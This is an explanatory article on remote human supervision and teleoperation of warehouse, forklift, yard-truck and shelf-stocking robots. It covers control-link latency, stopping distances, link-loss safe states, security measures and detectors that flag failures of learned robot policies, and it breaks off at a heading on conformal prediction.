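# Remote human supervision and teleoperation of robots in logistics and manufacturing

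## What remote supervision of robots is

In remote supervision, robots do most of the work themselves while a person elsewhere, called the operator, watches them, helps when the software cannot continue, and occasionally takes the controls. The people who work beside the robots are called on-site staff. Parcel warehouses run picking arms this way, and similar arrangements exist for forklifts, trucks that move trailers around freight yards, and robots that restock shop shelves. In ordinary remote control, by contrast, a person drives the machine the whole time. Classic factory robots repeat a programmed movement inside an enclosed cell, and whoever runs the cell deals with faults on the spot.

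### One failed pick, from start to finish

*Robots Work, People Rule*, by Suay, Majumdar and Grollman of the Texas company Plus One Robotics, describes a system that the company installed in a working warehouse. A robot arm picks up items and places them for shipping. Software detects the objects in a camera image and works out where the gripper can take hold. When a pick fails because the software misread the image or the gripper behaved unexpectedly, the system detects the failure and sends a request to a waiting operator, whom the company calls a crew chief. The operator opens the request in a web page, looks at the same image the software used, and clicks on the item the arm should take. The arm picks it and goes back to working alone.

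All of this takes five or six seconds, by the company's measurement. Without the remote operator, a worker would have to walk to the robot, which would take minutes or longer according to Suay and colleagues. The system also stores the image, the click and the successful pick, which engineers later use to retrain the vision software.

The operator received one image and responded with one click. The robot's software then worked out the reach and the grasp, so the operator never moved the arm. If the operator had taken a minute instead of five seconds, the warehouse would have lost a minute of one arm's output.

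### From driving to watching

Teleoperation means that a person at a distance directly controls the robot's movements through a live link. In February 2019, a driver for the start-up Phantom Auto sat in Mountain View, California, and for four days steered a truck in Atlanta, 2,500 miles away. According to *With driverless cars late, a startup tries remote-control trucks*, he towed trailers around a warehouse lot and backed them into loading docks. The operator needs live video, preferably from all sides, and often sound. He or she continuously controls the steering, speed and brakes, and the machine decides almost nothing. Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its display to the operator, or between a command and its execution. It matters more in teleoperation than in other forms of remote supervision because the operator steers using video that is always slightly out of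 date.

In remote assistance, the operator answers a question or picks an option, such as where to grasp, and the robot carries out the movement itself. The standard example is an operator clicking on a parcel. The operator may see only a still image, and the command may be a single point in it. The robot's software controls the path, speed and grip, and usually also determines whether help is needed.

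Remote supervision, in the narrow sense, means that a person monitors autonomous robots from a distance and intervenes only when needed. The operator may see a list of machines and their alarms, with camera views to open when something looks wrong, and can pause a robot, send it elsewhere, or temporarily switch to assistance or teleoperation. The phrase is also used more generally for the whole arrangement. EU machinery law has a narrower term, "supervisory function", for a remote device that receives alerts from autonomous mobile machinery and can give it a few limited orders.

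A single machine can move through the whole range in one shift. Third Wave Automation, a Californian maker of automated forklifts, sells trucks with four modes, which MHW Magazine's *Investors inject £21m into autonomous forklift platform* lists as fully autonomous, remote assist, remote operation and traditional manual driving. Companies also use the terms loosely. "Human in the loop" and "shared autonomy" can mean answering a robot's request with a click or steering the machine. Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* proposes more concrete questions: what data goes to the person and how often, what comes back, how fast the answer has to come, how many robots one person can help at a time, and what the robot does while it waits. The last question separates the cases better than any label. A picking arm can halt, but a halted vehicle may block an aisle, and a vehicle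 under direct control can only wait for the next command.

### Which machines need which kind of help

With picking arms, the remote operator mostly has to decide where the arm should grasp and click on that spot. Difficulties come from what appears in front of the camera, and Plus One Robotics mentions disintegrated packaging and long strips from paper rolls tangled with parcels on a conveyor. Sometimes the hardware is at fault. A worn suction cup causes repeated failed picks, and an operator who recognises the pattern can work around it until someone replaces the cup.

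Mobile robots and forklifts need human help more for getting unstuck than for grasping. FreightWaves' *This autonomous forklift isn’t afraid to ask for help* describes Third Wave's early truck as one that drives itself most of the time and signals for a person when it meets a new situation. Third Wave Automation (2026) claims that one operator can manage up to ten of its forklifts in typical operations. The number of robots one operator can handle at once, called the fan-out, depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with one robot, including the time it takes to understand its situation. Ten forklifts per operator is plausible only if neglect time is much longer than interaction time, and the company's announcement gives neither figure.

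Yard vehicles, such as the Atlanta truck, began closer to pure teleoperation. Reversing a trailer into a dock is a long, continuous manoeuvre that is hard to reduce to a question with four possible answers.

Store-shelf robots fall in between. In Tokyo, robot arms from the company Telexistence restock drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores, and about 60 people in a Manila office monitor them around the clock. When a robot drops a can, one of these workers may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to help recover it, according to a Rest of World report excerpted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. *One Cool Robot*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists unfamiliar items and obstructions as the other reasons for a takeover. The operator has to control the arm directly to recover a can that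 has rolled into a corner, because the can isn't an object they can select from a menu.

Humanoid robots are the hardest to classify. Because they have general-purpose bodies and face open-ended tasks, the help they need tends towards full teleoperation, in which operators control the robot by moving their own arms. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much teleoperation takes place. Plus One Robotics says the makers' videos do not always make clear when the robot is working alone, and suggests looking for hints in the companies' job advertisements.

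### Why companies pay for a person at a distance

The first reason to keep a remote person available is rare events. A warehouse does not control what manufacturers put in a box or what a shipper sticks on it, and nobody can list every combination of size, colour, tape and damage in advance. Each odd item may turn up only once in several days, too seldom for the software to learn from quickly, but odd items as a group turn up all the time. Packaging also changes with the season. Plus One Robotics argues that there will always be a lag before software can handle a new kind of package, and that a remote person keeps the line running in the meantime. This is a sound argument for having a person available, but it does not establish how many people are needed or for how long.

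Labour and cost are also reasons to use remote operation. *Scaling teleoperation of next-gen material handling equipment* (Crowe, 2021) mostly repeats Phantom Auto's argument: staff turnover in manufacturing reached 33% in 2018, and a driver in Ohio can operate a vehicle in California, so employers can hire wherever people are available or cheap. The Manila office extends this hiring across national borders. Its operators earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, while Japan is short of workers and wary of immigration.

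The savings from staff not having to walk to the robots are harder to estimate. Plus One Robotics calculates that 300,000 interventions in one warehouse would cost about $15 million with on-site staff ($50 each) and $750,000 with remote operators ($2.50 each), a saving of $47.50 per intervention. But the same article reports 3.8 million remote interventions on a sample of 60 robots and a saving of nearly $5 million in 2023. If both figures cover the same year, the saving was only about $1.30 per intervention. Remote help may be cheaper either way, but how much cheaper is unclear from the company's figures. Plus One Robotics also acknowledges that on-site staff are still needed to clear jams or fit new suction cups.

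Safety is another reason to operate forklifts remotely. Crowe cites an estimate by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that forklift incidents seriously injure about 20,000 workers a year in the United States. Moving the driver to an office protects the driver, but it does not by itself protect people on foot in the aisles, who now share the floor with a vehicle whose driver sees through cameras.

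Every answer an operator gives can also become training data, which may be worth more to some firms than the uptime. This means the operators in Manila are helping to train the systems meant to replace them.

### Where the arrangement came from

The technique is older than the industrial robot. Around 1945, Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let a person handle radioactive material from outside a sealed "hot cell". The operator moved one arm, the master, and linkages made a second arm inside the cell, the slave, copy it. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages, and closed-circuit television replaced the window, so the operator could be any distance away. Sheridan recounts this history and its first setback, signal delay, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. By 1965, laboratory experiments had shown that people control a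 distant arm or vehicle badly when the signal is delayed, and the same problem occurred on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor.

In 1967, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and his colleague William Ferrell proposed supervisory control to deal with delays in the link between person and machine. The person sends goals, plans and constraints instead of movements, and the machine carries them out with its own sensors and reports back on progress and difficulties. One control station can then serve many machines. Sheridan adds that the scheme helped even where the link had no delay, because avoiding a collision or holding on to a slipping object sometimes takes a quicker reaction than a distant person can manage. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) developed the idea for underwater vehicles, and Sheridan's 1989 review in *Automatica*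 listed warehousing among the possible applications.

In Japan, Susumu Tachi started from the operator's experience. *Forty Years of Telexistence* (Tachi, 2019) dates his idea to 19 September 1980. He reasoned that a person would feel present at a remote site if a robot's cameras could put on the person's retinas the same images that their own eyes would have received there. He combined this idea with supervisory control. In his design, several robots work alone and report to a supervisory computer, and the operator gives them broad commands. When a robot meets a task beyond its abilities, the operator switches into that robot and does the task through it. This is very nearly what happens in Manila. Telexistence, the company behind the shelf robots, took its name from Tachi's concept, and he is its chairman.

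Remote operation of commercial forklifts came much later. Phantom Auto had started with cars, and Fortune (2018) describes a ride in one on the streets of Las Vegas with the driver sitting in California. In early 2021, the logistics company Geodis, the truck maker Fenwick-Linde and Phantom Auto tested a remotely driven forklift between Levallois and Le Mans in France. The operator sat at a computer with a steering wheel and pedals. Phantom Auto shut down three years later, which its founder attributed partly to market conditions and a lack of funding in Forkliftaction's *Phantom Auto halts operations* (2024).

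Fernride, a Munich firm founded in 2019, fitted trucks at logistics hubs with cameras and software so that people could assist them remotely. It raised €75 million in all and turned towards military logistics, and in December 2025 the drone maker Quantum Systems bought it. Quantum Systems promised to keep the port and trucking business going (Sraders, 2025, *Quantum Systems buys autonomous trucking startup Fernride following pivot to defence*). Third Wave still sells forklifts, and since June 2026 it has done so in partnership with the Raymond Corporation, a Toyota subsidiary. Three companies are too few to show that full-time remote driving does not work as a business, and one of them, Phantom Auto, also sold software for watching many vehicles at once. The economics do favour supervision, though, because a truck driven remotely full-time still needs a driver, while one person supervising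 ten trucks might replace several.

### What an intervention is for

An intervention is any act by a person that changes, pauses, resets or completes what the robot was doing. Examples include clicking on a parcel on a screen, driving a truck out of a tight corner and stopping a forklift just before it hits someone. These acts serve different purposes, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what would have happened if nobody had acted.

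Most often the answer is that work would have stopped. The arm waits, parcels pile up, and the cost is lost output.

When remote supervision is meant to prevent harm, someone could be hurt if the supervisor misses a danger. Engineers do not normally rely on a person happening to notice, and instead assign the task to a safety function. This is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, and engineers build and test it to a stated reliability. A laser scanner that detects a person in the vehicle's path can trigger a protective stop automatically, while an emergency stop is triggered by a person. Either should bring the machine to a safe state, often a standstill, in which it poses no unacceptable risk. Crowe reports that Phantom Auto put such a scanner and matching safety controllers on vehicles that had a remote driver, so the company did not rely only on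 the driver to see and protect people nearby.

The third purpose is to produce training data, even when the robot might have managed without help. Engineers use the operators' recorded actions to improve a learned policy (robot control software trained on data instead of written as explicit rules) or a component such as the picking arm's vision model. After 15 weeks of operation, Suay and colleagues retrained that model on the operators' answers. Its average precision, a score for how well it detects objects, rose from 0.58 to 0.82 on the new images and stayed near 0.95 on the old ones. This result comes from one installation and was reported by its maker.

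The click on the parcel both keeps work moving and yields data, but it does not protect anyone. A published intervention rate does not distinguish between these functions, because it only divides the number of interventions by a stated base, such as picks, robot-hours or shifts. (Slashdot's figure of 4% "of the time" for the shelf robots could be an intervention rate or a share of operating time, which is a different measure.) A low rate is good evidence that the software copes with its ordinary work but poor evidence of safety, because software that fails to detect a person will not send a request about that person. Only an operator who was already watching could step in, and that operator sees the scene through a camera feed that arrives slightly late over a network.

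## The control link: delay, video and lost connections

Each camera image passes through several pieces of hardware and software before the operator sees it, and the operator's response passes through several more on the way back to the robot. Every stage adds delay, and this loop runs continuously when the operator steers a vehicle or moves an arm directly.

### From the camera to the brakes

The camera first exposes and reads out a frame. At 30 frames a second, a new frame comes every 33 milliseconds (ms), so the camera doesn't capture something that happens just after one exposure until the next. A computer on the robot then compresses the image, because uncompressed video would overload the network. The compressed frame crosses the network in packets, waits in a buffer that evens out irregular arrivals, and passes through a decoder to the screen. Engineers call the time from lens to screen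 the glass-to-glass latency. The operator sees the image, decides what to do and moves a joystick or pedal. The network carries the command back to the robot, whose controller reads it and passes it to the motors or brakes, which take time to act.

Lv, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMultiStream*, timed these stages in a system that sends a robot's camera images to a virtual-reality headset. On a wired local network, the median glass-to-glass latency was 60 ms when the processor compressed the video in software and 66 ms when dedicated hardware did it. With three cameras at higher resolution, it rose to 94 ms in software and 88 ms in hardware. Much of the design keeps images from queuing. A new frame replaces any older one still waiting for the encoder, since the operator has no use for an old picture. Frames are harder to drop once compressed, because most compressed frames store only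 the changes from earlier ones. If one is lost, the headset can show nothing new until a complete picture arrives. In the other direction, the operator's hand positions reached the robot in under 2 ms.

Delays are much longer for teleoperated road vehicles. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, a 2026 paper on field tests over 5G, reports an average total delay of 499 ms, excluding the operator's reaction time. The video delay was 193 ms, and the vehicle moved 306 ms after the operator did. The network accounted for only about 5% of the total, with about 15 ms of the video delay and 10 ms of the command delay.

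### Delay on 5G, Wi-Fi and long-distance links

Wi-Fi is often faster than 5G on average, but its delay varies more. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, sent messages between a gateway and an industrial controller in an office where other Wi-Fi networks were active, running 10,000 cycles for each set-up. Plain messages took 3.2 ms on average over Wi-Fi 6 and 15.4 ms over a private 5G network, but the slowest took 77 ms over Wi-Fi and 30 ms over 5G.

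*Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) reports delays measured in a stationary vehicle. The median time from the operator's movement to the vehicle's was 875 ms over Wi-Fi and 931 ms over commercial 5G, but the delay varied less over 5G, where the middle half of the measurements spanned 105 ms, compared with 198 ms over Wi-Fi. Most of the delay came from the vehicle's actuators.

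Delay varies more between complete systems than between networks. In *Teleopit* (2026), a humanoid robot on Wi-Fi responded in about 50 to 150 ms. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports a camera-to-screen delay of mostly 150 to 160 ms in a remote driving test, and adds another 18 to 20 ms for 5G. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) gives an average of 202 ms for the whole video path, with a standard deviation of 32 ms.

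The network matters more between continents, because no equipment can shorten the distance. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites a measured round trip of 136 ms between London and Silicon Valley. It uses 125 ms in each direction to represent a poor connection between Europe and East Asia, and 250 ms for a link through a geostationary satellite. Distance alone does not reliably predict delay, though. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Intervention Robots* (2026), a review of remotely controlled surgical robots, found reported delays from 30 to 163 ms at distances below 2,000 km.

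### What delay does to speed and accuracy

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology had ten volunteers drive a simulated mobile robot along a set route with a joystick. Software delayed their commands by 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms. The volunteers drove more slowly and strayed further from the route as the delay grew. The first statistically significant drop between neighbouring steps, in both speed and accuracy, was from 200 to 300 ms. Brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 ms.

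The paper suggests a maximum delay of 400 ms, because speed did not fall significantly beyond that point. This limit seems too high, since driving was already worse at 300 ms. Speed may have levelled off only because the drivers had no further way to compensate. With a sample of ten people in their early twenties, the lack of a significant drop below 200 ms also does not show that such delays are harmless.

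Besides delay, a link can suffer from jitter (delay that varies from moment to moment), lost packets and limited bandwidth. Chen and colleagues at King's College London tested these faults separately. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students each steered a guidewire through a plastic model of blood vessels under 15 network conditions, making 480 attempts in all. The task is surgical, but few experiments on warehouse robots separate the faults as clearly.

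Delay alone had little effect. Participants reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts at a one-way delay of 15 ms and in the same number at 300 ms. They took 9.5 seconds longer on average at 300 ms, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jitter of 20 to 80 ms around a delay of 200 ms had no consistent effect on how long they took either. Packet loss had a larger effect. At 5% loss, 28 of 32 attempts succeeded, and errors roughly doubled, from 0.56 to 1.19 per attempt. Although most attempts succeeded, all eight clinicians called that condition unacceptable.

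Cutting the link from 40 to 30 megabits a second raised the share of lost video packets from 0.01% to 4.5%. At 25 megabits a second, the picture froze so badly that nobody could do the task. The worst condition in the main study combined a 250 ms delay with jitter, packet loss and limited bandwidth. Under it, the success rate fell to 78%, and the average time rose to 94 seconds, from 64 seconds on the best link. That increase in time was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the increases relative to the two intermediate links were.

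Delay did much more harm in simulated driving. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), an automatic controller steered from delayed video in 180 simulated runs. It kept to its lane reliably up to a one-way delay of about 150 ms, but the share of completed runs collapsed somewhere between 150 and 225 ms. A human driver might anticipate better than the controller or react worse.

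The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. A guidewire stays where it is when the surgeon stops pushing, so the surgeon can wait for the picture to catch up, while a moving vehicle keeps going during the delay. Remotely controlled arms are usually more like the guidewire, and forklifts and yard trucks are more like the car. A lagging picture can also make operators who wear headsets feel sick.

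### How far a vehicle travels before it stops

Suppose a vehicle is moving at speed v when someone steps into its path. For a time t_video, the operator's screen still shows an empty aisle. The operator then needs t_reaction to recognise the danger and press stop, and the command needs t_command to reach the brakes. The vehicle covers v(t_video + t_reaction + t_command) in the meantime. Once it brakes with a steady deceleration a, it needs v/a seconds to stop and moves at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a. The total stopping distance is

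d = v(t_video + t_reaction + t_command) + v²/2a

The table compares a remote operator with an on-board sensor that triggers the brakes after 0.1 s. In both cases the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s, about the speed at which people switch from a fast walk to a run, and brakes at 1.5 m/s².

| Part of the stop | Remote operator | On-board sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Video delay, 0.2 s | 0.40 m | none |
| Human reaction, 1.0 s | 2.00 m | none |
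| Command delay, 0.05 s | 0.10 m | none |
| Sensor response, 0.1 s | none | 0.20 m |
| Braking | 1.33 m | 1.33 m |
| Total | 3.83 m | 1.53 m |

Eliminating network and camera delay would shorten the remote operator's stopping distance by half a metre. Most of the gap comes from human reaction time, which better technology can do little to reduce. The remotely driven vehicle would have to slow to just under 1 m/s to stop within the sensor's 1.53 m.

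Even these figures are optimistic. The 306 ms command delay from the road tests would add another half metre. The example also assumes the operator is already watching this vehicle. Five more seconds to notice an alert and open the right camera view would add 10 m. If the person in the aisle is walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, they cover nearly 4 m before it stops.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* claims that its 202 ms video delay allows safe driving below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, a vehicle travels 6.7 m during that delay and a one-second operator reaction, so the claim holds only if the road is clear for at least that distance plus the braking distance. Where people walk close to the machines, the vehicle itself has to detect them and stop.

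### Sending a goal instead of steering

Steering means making many small corrections, each based on a picture that is already old. At 2 m/s with a quarter of a second of total delay, the vehicle is half a metre from where the operator saw it by the time a correction takes effect. If the operator corrects again before seeing the result, the two corrections add up and the vehicle swings too far. Operators deal with this by moving a little, stopping to see what happened, and moving again. With half a second of delay per step, twenty steps add ten seconds of waiting.

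An operator who sends a goal or waypoint incurs that half second of delay only once, because the machine then makes the small corrections itself. Sheridan and Ferrell's supervisory control could therefore cope with long delays. For the same reason, a tenth of a second hardly matters to someone who needs five seconds to click on a parcel.

In *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality*, Outeiro, Holt and colleagues (2026) built a manufacturing cell in which a robot arm smooths 3D-printed metal parts by holding them in a bowl of abrasive material. The operator, who can be anywhere with a web browser, poses a virtual copy of the arm, and software checks the pose for collisions before sending it to the real arm. The round trip took 563 ms on average, mainly because the robot's control program only checked for new commands at intervals. Outeiro and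 colleagues consider this fast enough for programming the arm pose by pose, but too slow for manually guiding a tool into contact with a part.

Goals can go out of date because the scene may change after the operator has looked at it. A click on a parcel is useless if the conveyor has since moved the parcel. The operator can do other work while the robot carries out the command, as Rea and Seo (2022) point out in *Still Not Solved*, but must then work out afresh what the robot is doing when they return to it.

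### When the link fails

When a machine stops receiving messages, the operator may have nothing to send, or the connection may have broken. To tell these apart, engineers use a heartbeat, a short message that one side sends at fixed intervals whether or not it has anything else to send. The receiver restarts a timer at each heartbeat. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, before the next heartbeat arrives, the machine treats the link as lost and goes to its safe state.

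For a vehicle, the safe state usually means braking to a halt. The vehicle should not repeat its last command, because if that was "2 m/s forward", it would keep driving without operator control. An arm that receives target positions can hold the last one, as the laboratory arm in *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) does once a command is more than 500 ms old. Standing still can also be hazardous, for example when a forklift has a load in the air or a truck has stopped across an emergency exit. The designer has to choose a safe state for each situation and decide who may restart the machine when the link returns.

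The timeout length is a compromise between stopping distance and needless stops. With a half-second timeout, a vehicle at 2 m/s travels a metre after the link fails before it starts to brake. If the timeout is too short, ordinary delays trigger a stop. When Beuster and colleagues sent safety messages over their two wireless networks, the slowest message in each series took 73 to 90 ms on Wi-Fi and 52 to 61 ms on 5G. A 70 ms limit would therefore have stopped the machine at least once in every Wi-Fi series and never on 5G. If each cycle lasted 50 ms, the interval between the test sensor's readings, a series of 10,000 cycles took little more than eight minutes. Needless stops that frequent would be hard to tolerate in a busy warehouse.

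Raising the limit from 70 to 100 ms would have prevented all of those stops, while letting a vehicle travel 6 cm further before reacting to a lost connection. Longer interruptions are harder to handle this way. If a vehicle drives behind a steel rack and loses the signal for a second, waiting for the signal to return means 2 m of travel with nobody in control. Beuster and colleagues describe the 5G delays as bounded, but a few minutes of measurement in one office cannot rule out rare interruptions of this kind.

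A robot with enough autonomy could also carry on alone when the link is poor. Zhang and colleagues tested software that switches between a remote operator and a learned policy on the robot. The arm had to put toy ducks on a plate while a simulated network changed every eight seconds between good, poor and completely broken. In ten trials of each arrangement, the arm succeeded every time with the operator alone, nine times with switching, and five times with the policy alone. Switching cut the operator's share of control steps to 27%, but successful trials took 64 seconds on average, against 28 seconds with the operator alone. For this simple task, the arm was faster and slightly more reliable when it held still until the link recovered. Whether the operator time saved is worth a slower robot depends on how many other robots are waiting for the operator.

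### Teleoperation inside fleet software

Warehouses with many mobile robots run them through a fleet manager, software that assigns jobs and plans routes so that the robots do not block each other. VDA 5050 is a standard interface between fleet managers and robots from different makers. The fleet manager sends orders as lists of points and the paths between them, often one section at a time as the way ahead clears. Each robot reports its position and status. The standard has no built-in support for teleoperation, so companies usually add it separately for each type of robot.

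This causes trouble when an operator takes over. The fleet manager may keep sending orders to a robot that someone is driving by hand, or route another robot into its path. *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* (Wagner, Toenning and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension to the standard that deals with this. Each robot declares whether it supports teleoperation, and the fleet manager leaves out those that do not. When an operator starts a session, a separate teleoperation service takes control of the robot. The service forwards the operator's commands 20 times a second and reserves floor space with the fleet manager so that other robots keep clear. Video goes through its own server, so the robot does not have to send a separate stream to every viewer. Once the session ends, the fleet manager can skip the interrupted job, restart it, or let the same robot finish what remains.

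Wagner and colleagues tested the messages and video with a simulated robot on a private 5G network. Video took 15 ms on average to cross the real radio link. On a simulated version of that link, turning on the video cut the average delay of the other messages from about 20 ms to 11 ms, probably because a device with a steady stream to send gets regular transmission slots and no longer has to request one for each message. These figures exclude delays from the camera, the screen and the robot's motors. The team cites a forklift study in which capturing the image caused about 60% of the delay from camera lens to screen. The test also covered only one robot, while a real fleet would have many sharing the same radio capacity.

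### Safety messages on ordinary networks

Neither Wi-Fi nor 5G offers a strict enough guarantee for an emergency stop. Under the black-channel principle, engineers therefore assume that the network may lose, repeat, delay or corrupt any message, and they put all the checks in the devices at either end. The sender adds a sequence number and a checksum to each message. The receiver checks both and confirms that the message arrived in time. If any check fails, the machine goes to its safe state.

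The principle ensures that a machine detects a failed link, but it doesn't prevent the failure. If someone presses a remote stop button and the message is lost, the machine still stops, because the regular safety messages also fail to arrive and the timeout expires. Production is therefore lost whenever the radio is unreliable. *New EU Machinery Regulation*, a white paper from HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, warns of significant downtime, particularly in fleets of several hundred machines. It also describes a design problem for manufacturers, who have to split or merge two safety loops that run at different speeds. A remote stop can tolerate cycle times of up to several hundred milliseconds, but pedestrian detection needs a fast loop on the vehicle.

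Safety checks also add delay. In tests by Beuster and colleagues, the safety protocol raised the average delay on 5G from 15.4 to 27 ms because each cycle needed a request and a reply instead of a single message. Encryption added at most another 4 ms, but it had a larger effect on the small wireless sensors at the far end of the system, where the extra bytes in each message used up the available transmission time. A radio channel that could serve eight sensors with plain messages could serve four with safety checks and two with cryptographic protection added.

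That protection is necessary because a checksum detects only accidental changes. Anyone who can alter a message can also calculate a matching checksum. A message authentication code is similar but depends on a secret key, so someone without the key cannot produce a valid code.

### Unauthorised access

An ordinary industrial robot is difficult to misuse from outside because most of its controls are inside the building. A remotely operated robot accepts movement commands from a network, so an intruder could get in through the operator's computer, the video server, the fleet software or any account with access. The weak points are mostly familiar from office computing, such as shared passwords, outdated software and maintenance connections that nobody has closed, but here an intruder could move heavy machinery near people or stop a whole warehouse. Someone who can only watch the cameras still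 learns a lot about the site and its staff.

The finishing cell at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte combines the usual protections. Outeiro and colleagues give each operator a separate account, let only authorised accounts send commands, and encrypt all traffic. The robot's controller opens the connection to the server and accepts none from outside, so an intruder has nothing on the robot to connect to. Every command carries a number and a time, so the controller can discard any that are old or out of order, including a genuine command that someone has recorded and resent.

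Only one person should control a robot at a time, because valid commands from two people can be as dangerous as a false command. The VDA 5050 proposal partly addresses this by transferring control to the teleoperation service during a session. The service still has to refuse a second operator, and on-site staff need a way to override remote control. Logs of who connected, when, and what they sent help detect misuse and reconstruct accidents. EU machinery law now sets requirements on tampering and lost signals.

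None of this helps if an intruder has stolen a valid password, or if an authorised operator makes a mistake. Outeiro and colleagues therefore treat the operator's browser as untrusted. The robot's controller checks every command against fixed limits on the arm's joints and working area, and a light curtain around the cell blocks remote commands when someone walks in.

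## How a robot decides to call a person

Most calls for help begin when software on the robot detects that a measurement has crossed a limit. The measurement can be elapsed time, a reading from a sensor in the gripper, the vision software's confidence, or the output of a second model trained to recognise trouble.

### Timers, grippers and fixed rules

A timeout needs only a clock and some measure of progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule under which a robot exploring unknown ground sends an alert if it moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or covers no new area in 10 seconds. The second condition catches a robot that keeps driving but only retraces its route.

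On a picking arm, the gripper can supply the signal to call a person. A suction cup that has sealed against a parcel holds a vacuum, so if no vacuum builds up after contact, the pick has failed. If a gripper's fingers close all the way, they are holding nothing. Each check gives a yes or no, and an engineer can read the reason for each call in the log.

With a 12-second limit, a robot that needs help right away stands idle for 12 seconds before the timer alerts the operator. A much shorter limit would flag robots that are only waiting for another vehicle to pass. Gripper sensors are faster but check only one condition, such as whether a suction cup has a vacuum, so they can't detect that the cup is holding the wrong parcel.

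Engineers can also write more specific rules, for example that the gripper must not open until it is above the tote. Methods for checking a machine against such rules are called *formal methods*. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check past measurements from those that also forecast what the robot is about to do, which can warn before the robot breaks a rule. Both kinds of monitor detect only failures that someone anticipated when writing the rules.

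### Confidence scores

Vision software usually gives each output a confidence score, such as 0.93 for "this outline is a parcel". With a threshold of 0.8, the arm would pick that parcel but call a person for one that scored 0.7. This can prevent a failed pick, whereas a gripper sensor only detects the failure after it happens. However, the score measures how highly the software rates one answer relative to the others it can give, which can differ greatly from the probability that the answer is right.

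In some recent learned policies, the model's confidence in its movements is a poor predictor of failure. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Some VLAs build each movement from small units called tokens and assign each token a probability. *SAFE* (2025) tested four ways of turning these probabilities into a failure score on simulated tasks. It measured the results by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%, and the four methods averaged between 48% and 62%.

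*INSIGHT* (2025) had more success with token probabilities by training another model on how they change during a task. This method worked best when people had labelled the training data in detail. The probabilities therefore contain some information about failure, but a fixed cut-off on a single value captures little of it.

### Detectors for learned policies

A learned policy can fail without producing an error message. In examples from *SAFE*, policies missed their grasp and went on to "place" an object they were not holding. Researchers therefore train a second model to monitor the policy. This model may use camera images, the policy's internal activity or its planned movements to update a failure score throughout the task. The robot calls a person when the score crosses a threshold.

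Some detectors learn only from successful runs and flag anything unfamiliar. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared several of these at the Toyota Research Institute in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). One method trains a small network to copy the output of another network whose settings are random and fixed. The copying error is small in situations like those in the training data and larger in others, so it measures how unfamiliar a situation is.

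Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. These figures use the best detector for each test, so a company that has to choose one in advance should expect lower accuracy.

A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation, so the detector described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only if the situation is unfamiliar and the policy's possible next movements are scattered. To check for scatter, the software has the policy generate many possible movements from the same image. If these fall into clear groups, such as passing left or right of an obstacle, the policy has workable plans, but if they are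 scattered, it probably does not. Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, but the detector raises no alarm when a policy moves decisively in the wrong direction.

Other detectors learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. The one in *SAFE* uses the internal activity of a VLA, which tends to drift into the same region during failures even when the tasks differ. On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, it reached a ROC-AUC of 77 to 78%, against 74% for the best alternative. For the real-robot tests, the team recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks. Few warehouses would want to produce 390 failures just to train a detector, though many may already have failures on record.

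*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure detector built at Siemens that uses only the written task and the camera images, so it does not depend on how the robot's controller works. In 40 trials with two real arms packing reels into a tote, it detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery without cause. In 40 simulated sorting trials, it detected 11 of 12 failures.

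These results are good, but the samples are small. With 18 real failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. There were no false alarms in 40 trials, but the true false-alarm rate could still be one in 14.

Results vary widely between studies. *ARMADA* (2025) reports an average accuracy of nearly 95% across four real tasks, while in one test in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) the best detector raised no false alarms but caught only 52% of failures. Accuracy can also mislead, because if a robot fails on 2% of its picks, a detector that never calls a person is still 98% accurate.

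The robot also has to call for help early enough. One method that Xu and colleagues tested took 1.45 seconds to generate the 256 possible movements it needed at each step, and it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended. *ReAP* (2026) therefore uses a measure that rewards early warnings and penalises missed failures and false alarms.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

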